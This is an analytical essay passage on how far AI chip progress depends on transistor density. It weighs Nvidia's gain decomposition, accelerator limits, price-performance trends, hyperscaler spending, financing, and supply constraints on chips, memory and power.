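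Even 10% a year may be optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* described an earlier imec roadmap that had CFETs arriving in 2028, so this date has also slipped by five years. CFETs are also still far from mass production. In 2026 imec reported that a better way of wiring the lower transistors had raised the share that survived manufacturing from 45% to 85%, but a commercial chip has billions of transistors and needs nearly all of them to work.

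Denser chips might not be faster either. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes simulations of a small test circuit at the A7, A5 and A3 nodes. Shrinking the circuit narrows its channels, so the transistors drive less current, and it increases unwanted electrical effects between neighbouring parts. The engineers needed further design changes from node to node just to keep the circuit at the same speed without too much extra heat. imec adds that manufacturers are reluctant to adopt a new type of transistor because it requires huge investments in tools, and that they want to know it will last several generations.

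Stacking transistors could at least get SRAM shrinking again. *IBM charts a path to A7 CFET chips* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that IBM has built an A7 research chip with stacked transistors, and that IBM says the technology could make SRAM cells 40% smaller than on the 2 nm platform it presented five years earlier. If a manufacturer achieved that in production, the same area would hold about 1.7 times as many cells.

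### The dispute over cost per transistor

International Business Strategies estimated that cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm, and figures from Milind Shah of Google support this. He said 100 million logic gates have cost about the same since the 28 nm generation, and slightly more at 5 nm and 3 nm. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* reports his claim but doubts it. One of Nvidia's mid-sized graphics chips had 3.5 billion transistors in 2012, and its modern counterpart has 35 billion, yet graphics cards do not cost ten times as much. Intel's top desktop processor went from a little over 2 billion transistors to about 25 billion in a decade, while its price fell from just under $600 to about $550.

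Retail prices are an imperfect guide to manufacturing cost because they also cover design, packaging and profit. If Intel's cost per transistor had not fallen, the silicon in the newer processor would cost about 12 times as much as in the older one. For the newer silicon to cost less than the processor's $550 price, the older silicon must have cost less than about $50. That is possible, but Intel would make very little on the newer chip unless the older silicon cost much less than that. The comparison makes it less likely that cost per transistor has not fallen at all since 28 nm, but doesn't rule it out. It is also weak evidence about costs for TSMC's customers, which depend on the prices TSMC sets.

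G. Dan Hutcheson, who has championed Moore's law for more than 40 years, now argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) that the cost per unit of area of a wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips) is rising faster than transistor density. In his view, manufacturers can no longer rely on shrinking transistors to cut costs, but they can still use it, together with better materials, to make chips more valuable.

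Whether buyers of 2 nm chips pay more per transistor depends mainly on the wafer price. Density is 1.15 times that of 3 nm, so each transistor costs more if the wafer price rises by over 15%. Jones puts the 3 nm price thousands of dollars below $20,000, so the break-even price for 2 nm is below $23,000. TSMC is widely rumoured to charge $30,000, which would raise the price per transistor by at least 30%. Jones thinks that is too high for customers who buy in volume, and notes that similar rumours overstated the price of 3 nm wafers. He and Hutcheson could both be right if the price were, for example, $25,000, which is well below the rumoured price but above break-even.

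Density has also become harder to improve. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that doubling it took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. The industry kept up the pace for decades by funding ever more research, so future gains depend partly on who is willing to keep funding it. Increasingly, that funding comes from AI companies and their suppliers. Hutcheson points out that high-performance computing, which is largely AI and data centres, brought in 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A sharp fall in AI spending would therefore probably slow density growth.

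## How much of the gain in AI chips comes from smaller transistors

AI chips have improved much faster than transistor density, so smaller transistors can explain only part of the gain. Estimates of their share range from 13% to about 70% of log growth, mostly because the estimates count different things and divide the credit differently.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

The low figure comes from Nvidia. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk he gave as the company's chief scientist, traced the inference speed of its chips over ten years. The K20X, at the start of that period, could do 3.94 trillion operations a second. The H100, at the end of it, could do 4,000 trillion. Dally split this thousandfold gain into four factors:

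| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | × 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | × 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process (28 nm to 5 nm) | × 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | × 2 | 10% |

The largest factor comes from less precise arithmetic. A chip stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits, and Nvidia went from 32 bits to 8. Neural networks tolerate the coarser rounding well. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length. Numbers a quarter as long should therefore save a factor of about 16, which matches the gain Dally reports. His figures for an old 45 nm process fit this pattern, with a 32-bit integer multiplier taking up 12 times the area of an 8-bit one and using about 15 times the energy.

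Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. If the instruction is to multiply two 16-bit numbers and add a third, the arithmetic uses only 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy is overhead. Nvidia's newer chips have units called tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers with a single instruction. That instruction does 110 picojoules of arithmetic with the same 30 picojoules of overhead, so the overhead is only about a fifth of the total.

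Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The A100 and H100, Nvidia's main AI chips before its current generation, can do this if a developer has set two of every four weights (the network's parameters) to zero. A model without those zeros runs at half the advertised speed, so this doubling is the least dependable of the four gains.

That leaves 2.5-fold for three changes of manufacturing process. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's write-up of the talk, presents this as a break with the days of Moore's law and Dennard scaling. Nvidia sells chip design, so it has some interest in crediting design with most of the gain, but Dally's chart contains good evidence for that view. Between the P100 and the Q8000, speed rose from 21 to 261 trillion operations a second, a 12-fold gain, while Nvidia was still using the 16 nm generation. Tensor cores and 8-bit numbers arrived in those years.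 The chart measures speed per chip, so larger chips could account for some of the increase, but hardly for most of it.

### Why density can also account for 70%

The high figure comes from an informal estimate that, with precision and sparsity held constant, operations per square millimetre of chip grew about 1.35-fold a year. Transistor density contributed 1.25-fold and chip design 1.1-fold. (These multiply to 1.375 because all three numbers are rounded.) Density's share of log growth is ln 1.25 / ln 1.375, or 70%.

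One reason for the gap is that this estimate leaves out number formats and sparsity. Without them, Dally's thousandfold gain shrinks to 12.5 × 2.5 = 31-fold over ten years, or 1.41-fold a year, which is close to the informal estimate. Epoch AI's older series, which counts 32-bit operations per dollar, doubles every 2.46 years, or grows about 17-fold in ten. The three numbers describe speed per chip, per square millimetre and per dollar, so they should not agree exactly, but they all suggest that at constant precision AI chips improved by a factor of tens in a decade, far less than a thousandfold.

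However, removing formats and sparsity only raises the share of Dally's process factor from 13% to 27%. The rest of the gap comes from how he counts the gains from extra transistors. A tensor core saves on instructions, but it also needs space for many multipliers side by side, which denser chips provide. By the estimates in *Defying Moore*, a study of AI chip design in *Communications of the ACM*, a circuit at 5 nm takes up about 19% of the area it needed at 16 nm. Those process changes alone made room for about five times as many transistors, before counting the earlier step from 28 nm to 16 nm. Dally credits all the steps together with only a 2.5-fold gain, so his 12.5-fold gain for complex instructions must include much of what the new transistors contributed.

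As a check, we can split the 31-fold gain by starting from density instead. If density grows 1.25-fold a year, it grows 9.3-fold in ten years, which leaves 31 / 9.3 = 3.3-fold for design. That is 1.13-fold a year, close to the informal estimate of 1.1.

| What is counted | Gain in ten years | Part credited to smaller transistors | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with Dally's process factor | 1,000 | 2.5 | 13% |
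| Everything, with density growing 1.25-fold a year | 1,000 | 9.3 | 32% |
| Constant precision, with Dally's process factor | 31 | 2.5 | 27% |
| Constant precision, informal estimate | 24 | 9.3 | 70% |

The second row is probably the most useful for estimating the effect of a density freeze. AI developers did benefit from shorter number formats, so the total should include them. But extra multipliers take up chip area, and Dally's accounting doesn't show how much adding them depended on density. If density had frozen at the start of the ten years he covers and designers had made every other improvement, the gain would have been about 110-fold instead of 1,000-fold. That assumes speed falls in proportion to the number of transistors, which slightly overstates the loss, because designers short of space would have used it more carefully.

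### The accelerator wall

If transistor density stops increasing, designers have to get more out of the same number of transistors. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to measure how well designers have done this with accelerators, which are chips specialized for one kind of calculation. They worry that people expect specialization to replace better transistors, when the gains from specialization have depended on those transistors.

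Their method is to estimate how much faster a chip should be on physical grounds alone, and to see whether it did any better. They collected datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and fitted a model that takes a chip's process node, its area or transistor count, its clock frequency and the power it can use. From these the model predicts the chip's physical potential relative to an older chip. They then calculate

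specialization return = measured gain / gain in physical potential

Suppose a new chip has four times as many transistors as an old one and each switches twice as fast, so its physical potential is 8 times as high. If the new chip runs 8 times as fast, the return is 1, and better transistors account for the whole gain. If it runs 16 times as fast, the return is 2. Physical potential is somewhat broader than Moore's law because it includes transistor speed and power as well as density.

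| Type of chip | Measured gain | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips | 510-fold | 1.7 |
| Video decoders | up to 64-fold | below 1 for the fastest |
| GPUs running video games | 13- to 16-fold | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Neural networks on reprogrammable chips | 9- to 24-fold | up to 6 |

The Bitcoin result is striking because miners had a strong incentive to specialize their chips. Moving from ordinary processors to the first custom mining chips brought a roughly thousandfold gain, but after that, better transistors supplied nearly all the progress. Fuchs and Wentzlaff think the same will happen elsewhere, because there are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation on a given number of transistors, and each design trick yields its gain only once. They also simulated accelerators for 16 kinds of calculation and found that the main source of speed was partitioning, or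 splitting the work among more units running in parallel, which requires more transistors.

Neural networks were the exception, with a clear improvement beyond what the transistors explain. In a later post for the computer architecture group SIGARCH, Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young, with researchers still inventing new ways to do the calculations. They expected the returns to level off as the field matured, and in their data the fastest designs had already stopped improving by this measure.

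Dally's figures fit this account fairly well. Nvidia's chips were built for graphics in 2012, and converting them into AI chips looks like the jump from ordinary processors to Bitcoin miners, but spread over several generations. If so, the 12.5-fold gain from complex instructions is mostly one-time. Overhead is already down to about a fifth of the energy of a matrix instruction, so removing it entirely would save no more than that.

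The forecast is less convincing than the measurements. Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nm would be the last process node, and projected that neural-network chips could become another 2.1 to 3.4 times faster before reaching their limit. Manufacturers have since reached 2 nm. The neural-network data also covered only four years of designs on reprogrammable chips, which few developers use for large models. Fuchs and Wentzlaff say that mature uses such as graphics are easier to predict.

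A follow-up paper, *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026), models eight future generations, from 3 nm to a node called A1.8. Yu and Wentzlaff find that for performance to keep rising as it did in the past, chips would have to become at least 78 times larger, at 117 times the manufacturing cost. A single chip could not grow that much, because the machines that print chips can expose only about 830 square millimetres at a time and the H100 already fills that area. Stacking layers of silicon would help, and although it concentrates the heat, they find that liquid cooling could remove enough of it for a limited number of layers.

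They estimate what it would take to keep the old pace with current methods. Their result doesn't show that progress must stop, and they suggest ways to use less silicon, such as reconfigurable circuits that several applications can share. Sharing circuits helps a single AI chip less than it helps a phone, which has many separate accelerators that sit idle most of the time.

### A 12 nm design against 5 nm chips

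*Defying Moore* reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about specialization. It starts from the observation that AI chips spend much of their time waiting. For a large language model, it assumes that 64% of the running time is limited by arithmetic, 26% by how fast data arrives from memory, and 10% by small operations that cannot fill the chip. Moving a design from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds these up by different amounts:

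- Arithmetic runs 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many units fit into the space and each is about 2.2 times as fast.
- Memory traffic gains nothing, because the speed of the memory connection doesn't depend on the process node.
- Small operations gain about 2.6-fold, if their speed grows with the square root of the available area.

The total follows from adding up the time that remains:

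speedup = 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

By the usual reading of Moore's law, three generations should bring an 8-fold gain. The model predicts only a 1.45-fold speedup from 7 nm to 3 nm, and 1.3-fold for a wider set of AI tasks. When the researchers tested the model on two existing Nvidia chips, its predicted speedups for whole applications matched or somewhat exceeded the measured ones, so it doesn't seem to underestimate the benefit of newer processes.

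The 2.9-fold gain comes from better transistors with memory unchanged, but real chip makers improve both. Making memory three times as fast would, on its own, speed up the 12 nm chip by only 1.2-fold. Combined with the move to 3 nm, it gives a 5.9-fold speedup, more than the 3.5-fold from multiplying the two separate gains, so faster arithmetic and faster memory each help more when the other improves. The model therefore supports the claim that denser chips alone do little for AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI could do without them.

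The study's second claim is that a better design can make up for an older manufacturing process. It describes Galileo, a chip that resembles a GPU without the parts that AI doesn't need and with more efficient ways of moving data between its units. Galileo exists only as a simulation. The researchers recorded the operations that real AI software carries out, estimated how long Galileo would take over each, and used standard models to estimate its area and power. The Nvidia chips in the comparison are real, and their speeds come from published results and measurements.

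| | Galileo G7 against the A100 | Galileo G5 against the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm against 7 nm | 12 nm against 5 nm |
| Chip area (mm²) | 498 against 840 | 830 against 840 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 324 against 312 | 590 against 756 |
| Speed at inference | 2.5 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Speed at training | 2.2 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |

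The smaller version has about the same peak speed as the A100, so its advantage comes almost entirely from keeping its units busy. That is plausible, since chips often leave much of their capacity unused in practice. But the advantage had nearly disappeared by the next process generation. To match the H100's peak speed at 12 nm, Galileo would have had to be larger than manufacturers can print, and it was slower than the H100 at one important task, training the language model BERT. The researchers attribute the slower training to the H100's use of 8-bit numbers, which Galileo could adopt.

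Simulations also leave out many things that go wrong in real chips, and the study acknowledges that developing software has been a serious obstacle for companies trying to compete with Nvidia. The larger Galileo has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. Dally estimated that it takes 20 GPUs just to hold one copy of GPT-4's parameters, and it would take two and a half times as many chips with 40% of the memory. This didn't matter in the study's comparison, which used older and much smaller models.

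Even if Galileo performed exactly as the simulation predicts, it would be faster still if built at 5 nm. If the study is right, designers could still make chips perhaps two or three times faster after transistor density stopped increasing. That would make up for only a few years of lost density growth.

### What a dollar buys

For AI developers, a chip's speed matters mainly in relation to its price. In its newer series, Epoch AI divides the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. This price-performance grew about 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. In the older series, it grew about 33% a year between 2006 and 2021. The two series use different measures, but there is no sign that growth in price-performance slowed along with growth in transistor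 density.

Shorter number formats don't explain the increase of 49% a year, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same. Developers who can use the shorter formats gain more than 49% a year.

The growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year when buyers switched from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) to its Blackwell generation. A trend fitted to three years with one big product change in the middle could easily be off. But the rate looks similar over a longer period. A GB300, one of the Blackwell chips, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which also works out at roughly 49% a year.

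*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the future growth of AI computing, puts the H100 at 1,000 trillion operations a second and the GB200, the first Blackwell chip to sell in large numbers, at 2,500 trillion. The H100 is a 5 nm chip. When GB200 sales began in late 2024, the densest process in volume production was 3 nm, which fits about 1.3 times as many transistors into a chip with TSMC's standard mix of circuits. Even a full move to 3 nm would therefore have supplied only 29% of the growth in speed, measured on a log scale. The remaining factor of 1.9 had to come from other sources, such as more silicon in each unit or better design.

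*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that each GB200 costs about $55,000 and each H100 about $45,000, including servers, networks and buildings. The GB200 therefore costs about 1.2 times as much but is 2.5 times as fast, which doubles the operations per dollar in about two years. Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip and puts the GB200 at 1.76 times the H100. This higher ratio makes sense if much of the surrounding equipment costs about the same per chip regardless of the chip's speed.

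Prices can also change without technical progress. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the same chip became 25% more cost-effective. Google's TPU v6e, which the company designs for its own use, gives nearly six times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Epoch AI warns that this comparison overstates Google's advantage because it sets Google's procurement cost against a price that includes Nvidia's profit. But it suggests how far prices could fall if competition becomes stronger.

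Silicon is a very small part of the price of an H100. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for roughly 60 whole chips of that size. Even at $20,000 a wafer, which is more than Scotten Jones's estimate for the newer 3 nm process, the silicon for each H100 would cost about $330, or 1.3% of its 2025 price. If half the chips were faulty, the silicon cost per working chip would still be under 3% of the price. The buyer pays mostly for memory, packaging, design, and above all Nvidia's margin.

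Rising wafer prices matter much less for AI chips than for cheap electronics. If the price of a wafer doubled, Nvidia's costs would rise by a few hundred dollars on a product that sells for tens of thousands. If transistor density stopped improving, chip makers could still improve their products by putting more silicon into each one at little extra cost. Power use limits this, because two chips of the same design use twice as much electricity as one. New manufacturing processes could still reduce the energy used per operation, however.

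Rising transistor density therefore contributes only modestly to current gains in price-performance. Epoch AI's figure for price-performance growth is 49% a year. If density grows 8% a year and buyers receive the whole benefit, density accounts for 19% of that growth, measured in logarithms. The true share may well be lower, because the cost per transistor is falling more slowly than density is rising, if it is falling at all.

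### How much room the other sources have left

Using fewer bits per number may soon stop making chips faster, even if it supplied most of the past gain. Nvidia went from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8, and developers are now moving to 4. After that, only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and then to 1. Each halving doubles the speed on the H100, so going from 8 bits to 1 would bring at most an 8-fold gain.

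Developers will probably have to stop well before that to preserve accuracy. With 4 bits a chip can distinguish only 16 values, and rounding to ordinary 4-bit integers can cause errors of up to 33%. Dally proposes spacing the values logarithmically, closer together for small numbers and further apart for large ones, which cuts the worst error to 9%. Another of his methods gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that the available values cover the range the group uses. An Nvidia test chip that used this method with 4-bit numbers performed 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, about ten times the H100's figure, with almost no loss of accuracy on BERT. The chip was tiny and ran at its lowest voltage on inputs that were half zeros, so a commercial product would not be nearly as efficient. Merritt reports that Dally remains confident the rapid gains will continue.

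Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI best known for making models work with shorter number formats, thinks the hardware gains are nearly over. He made this case in a December 2025 essay and again on the podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where his central claim was that GPUs "won't improve meaningfully". He argues that computation has diminishing returns because it is physical, and that much of the problem is moving data to where the chip needs it.

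By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules of energy, but reading one of them from external memory takes 640. Reading it takes about 50 from a large memory on the chip and about 5 from a small one next to the multiplier. Designers can therefore save a lot of energy by keeping data close, but this requires on-chip memory, which has almost stopped shrinking. That makes data movement hard to improve, and it means the slowdown in density may hurt AI chips more than one would expect from the average figures.

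Dan Fu of Together AI, which rents out computing power and writes software to make it run faster, wrote a reply. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his argument, leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and inference often achieves less than 10%. Fu also says that current models lag behind the hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and the largest clusters of new chips have yet to show their effect. He expects the next tenfold gain to come from better use of the hardware, along with training in 4-bit numbers.

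The tenfold figure is possible but generous. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would give a 5-fold gain, and going from 8 bits to 4 would double that to tenfold. But no developer gets close to 100%, and at 50% the total gain would be 5-fold. Shorter formats also tend to lower utilization, because a chip that calculates faster spends more time waiting for data unless the memory speeds up too. Still, Dally's slides show that better software alone made Nvidia's existing A100 chips up to 2.5 times as fast in standard training tests, the same factor he credits to a decade of new manufacturing processes.

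Dettmers and Fu disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Unused capacity in existing chips is not evidence that future chips will be much better, and a stall in hardware would not stop developers from using that capacity. A tenfold gain equals almost six years of growth at the recent 49% a year, so the unused capacity Fu describes could offset a hardware stall for some time, but not indefinitely.

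Density may have more room to grow than any of these. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites an analysis of physical and manufacturing limits, according to which a further 20- to 100-fold increase is likely achievable. It also cites the industry's 2022 roadmap, which projected that the shrinking of chip features would level off around 2028. But manufacturers are increasing density by only 8% a year, and at that rate even a 20-fold increase would take 39 years.

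## How far more spending can replace better chips

A developer who cannot get better chips can still buy more of the existing ones. If transistor density stopped growing at its recent 8% a year, a developer could make up the loss by raising its hardware budget 8% a year faster than planned, so that after five years it would be spending 47% more than planned. Replacing all the growth in price-performance, which is 49% a year, would take 7.3 times the planned budget after five years. AI companies could probably afford the 47% increase, but whether they could afford the larger one depends on how long their budgets can keep growing.

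### What has made training compute grow

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the growth in compute even though the periods differ. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth and better price-performance for about one quarter.

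*Slowdown After 2028*, the 2025 essay that compared the cost of H100 and GB200 systems, finds a similar split using different data. It compares the largest training systems over time, from about 24,000 A100 chips for GPT-4 in 2022 to the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The systems' speed rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for 27% of the growth on a log scale. Higher spending accounts for the rest.

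The two totals differ because the essay measures how fast the system is, while Epoch AI counts all the operations in a training run, which also depend on how long the run lasts. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and 3.55 × 1.4 is almost exactly 5. Such rough data hardly deserve to agree so well, but they allow a finer split:

| Source | Growth per year | Share of log growth |
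|---|---|---|
| More money for hardware | × 2.4 | 54% |
| Longer training runs | × 1.4 | 21% |
| Price-performance | × 1.49 | 25% |
| Training compute | × 5 | 100% |

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that the trend toward longer runs will reach this limit around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029). Even without a slowdown in chips or budgets, growth in training compute would then fall to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers bought chips faster to compensate.

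Transistor density accounts for at most a fifth of the growth in price-performance, and so for at most 5% of the growth in training compute. Most of that growth in compute has so far come from higher spending, so AI progress depends heavily on how much people are willing to spend.

### The argument that spending must flatten

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that this change will come soon. Its first premise is that the cost of a frontier training system is growing faster than any company's income can. The 2024 systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion, including buildings and networks, and the 2026 one costs $22 billion to $28 billion. On the same trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay describes the 2028 figure as borderline plausible.

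The next premise is how much AI can earn. Judging by today's technology giants, a product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world brings in about $100 billion a year. AI that could do a large part of people's work would compete for the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI remains only mildly useful, one company might be able to build a $200 billion site every two years but not a $770 billion training system, so budgets would stop growing sometime between 2028 and 2030.

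Training systems would then grow only as fast as price-performance. At 3.55-fold a year, they get about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, another factor of 2,000 takes

ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) = 22.6 years

which is why the essay expects the next gain of that size only around 2050.

That date is probably somewhat too late. If customers stopped spending more, chip sellers would have to cut their margins, which could lower the cost of a training system by up to 60%. But they could do so only once, and it would save less than three years. Budgets are also unlikely to stay completely flat. If they grew 10% a year, the second factor of 2,000 would take under 18 years. A comparison with the dot-com boom suggests slower growth, of roughly 5% a year. The boom's largest projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies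 could afford about $80 billion a year.

On this argument, the slowdown starts because spending grows more slowly, not because chips stop improving. Chip improvements then matter much more, since better price-performance supplies only a quarter of the growth in training compute while budgets are rising fast, but nearly all of it when budgets are flat.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

The evidence supports the claim that spending is growing faster than income at the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centres. Epoch AI found that since 2023, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment, has grown about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) estimates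 that this will happen a quarter earlier. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow at the time of Epoch AI's analysis, while Microsoft's would not until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, although its operating cash flow rose by 30%.

None of this has slowed the companies' spending yet. Wall Street's forecast of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. The companies are still profitable, and they have begun to raise money from investors. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

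The AI developers' revenue, by contrast, has grown even faster than their costs. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which is a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Revenue at May's rate would have covered that, but not much else. The two companies' combined revenue was most of the way to the $100 billion a year that the essay associates with a mildly useful product, several years before the essay expects budgets to flatten.

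Lenders have also been willing to pay in advance. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing it. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt.

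Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, and that seems right for the next year or two. But only 13% of the money in that deal came from lenders who relied solely on Anthropic and the value of the chips. Most of the rest depends on a guarantee from Broadcom, a supplier to the AI industry. Lenders would most need that guarantee if demand for AI fell, when Broadcom would be losing sales too.

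The essay's conclusion is hard to avoid in the longer run. If capital spending kept growing at 70% a year from $730 billion in 2026, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030, or about 5% of today's world output. Spending that much would require the kind of commercial success that the essay treats as an exception.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reaches a similar date with a different argument. Developers can increase their computing power faster than the AI industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they reach about 80% within five years. After that, continuing to quadruple every year would require more than doubling the world's AI capital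 spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Better chips matter more as this happens. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is consistent with spending rising 70% a year and performance per dollar rising 49% (1.7 × 1.49 = 2.53). Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

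| | Growth per year | Share from price-performance | Share from density, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | × 5 | 25% | 5% |
| All AI chips sold | × 2.5 | 43% | 8% |
| All AI chips sold, if spending is flat | × 1.49 | 100% | 19% |

Growth in a company's total computing power would slow only gradually to the rate in the last row, because old chips keep working. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then went flat, the world's stock of AI computing power would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Before subtracting chips that wear out, the stock would be about five times as large after those three years.

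### Lead times

Money also takes time to turn into chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait after deciding to invest a given amount in computing:

| What the developer has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
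| Build a very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch AI expects this to slow growth, because investors will wait to see what one round of investment earns before they pay for a larger one. At the time of its forecast, OpenAI owned or rented more than $15 billion worth of computing and was expanding it about 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that rate gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

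The forecast lead times look about right. Developers can now build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, the fast end of the range, and xAI built the first version of its Colossus site in 122 days. The assumption that investors wait for results looks less accurate. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, so its spending growth has sped up since the forecast. Anthropic's lenders committed much of their money before its revenue rose sharply. Investors did not wait for results in 2026, though they may when the sums are ten times larger.

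Projections for the largest sites show some slowing. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, close to the trend in *Slowdown After 2028*. The current record holder, Colossus 2, is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, more than the essay projected for Abilene. But the essay's trend requires a training system equivalent to about 15 million H100s in 2028, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach only 3.7 million by January of that year. Developers could still keep to the trend by training one model across several sites, or a larger site could appear at short notice.

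### Chip factories and memory

An AI chip needs three things that few factories can make: a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins them. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge processor silicon.

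AI companies could in principle get about eight times as much processor silicon as they do now without any new factories, by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. If their use of silicon grew 70% a year, in line with their spending, they would reach that limit in about four years, in 2029. A new factory takes four to five years to build, so manufacturers would need to start on additional ones well before then.

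Spending can remove a shortage quickly, as it did with chip packaging. Epoch AI describes packaging as the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

More memory is harder to buy, because AI companies already buy nearly all the HBM there is. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52% to 63% of designers' spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while processor silicon stayed at 13% to 14%. HBM consists of DRAM, whose density doubles only about once a decade, so getting more memory mostly means making more silicon. Manufacturers can do that, and the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Spending on memory is already replacing progress in density, but at a high price.

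When supply can't keep up, some of the extra money only raises prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, despite record capital spending. Hourly GPU rental prices have risen by around 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, although newer chips do more work per dollar of purchase price. A developer that rents its chips may therefore have got fewer operations per dollar, even though hardware improved rapidly that year.

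### When power is the limit

Electricity changes the calculation. A data centre with a fixed power connection can't simply add chips, however much money its owner has. What it can do is

operations per second = watts × operations per joule

and the price of a chip does not appear in this formula.

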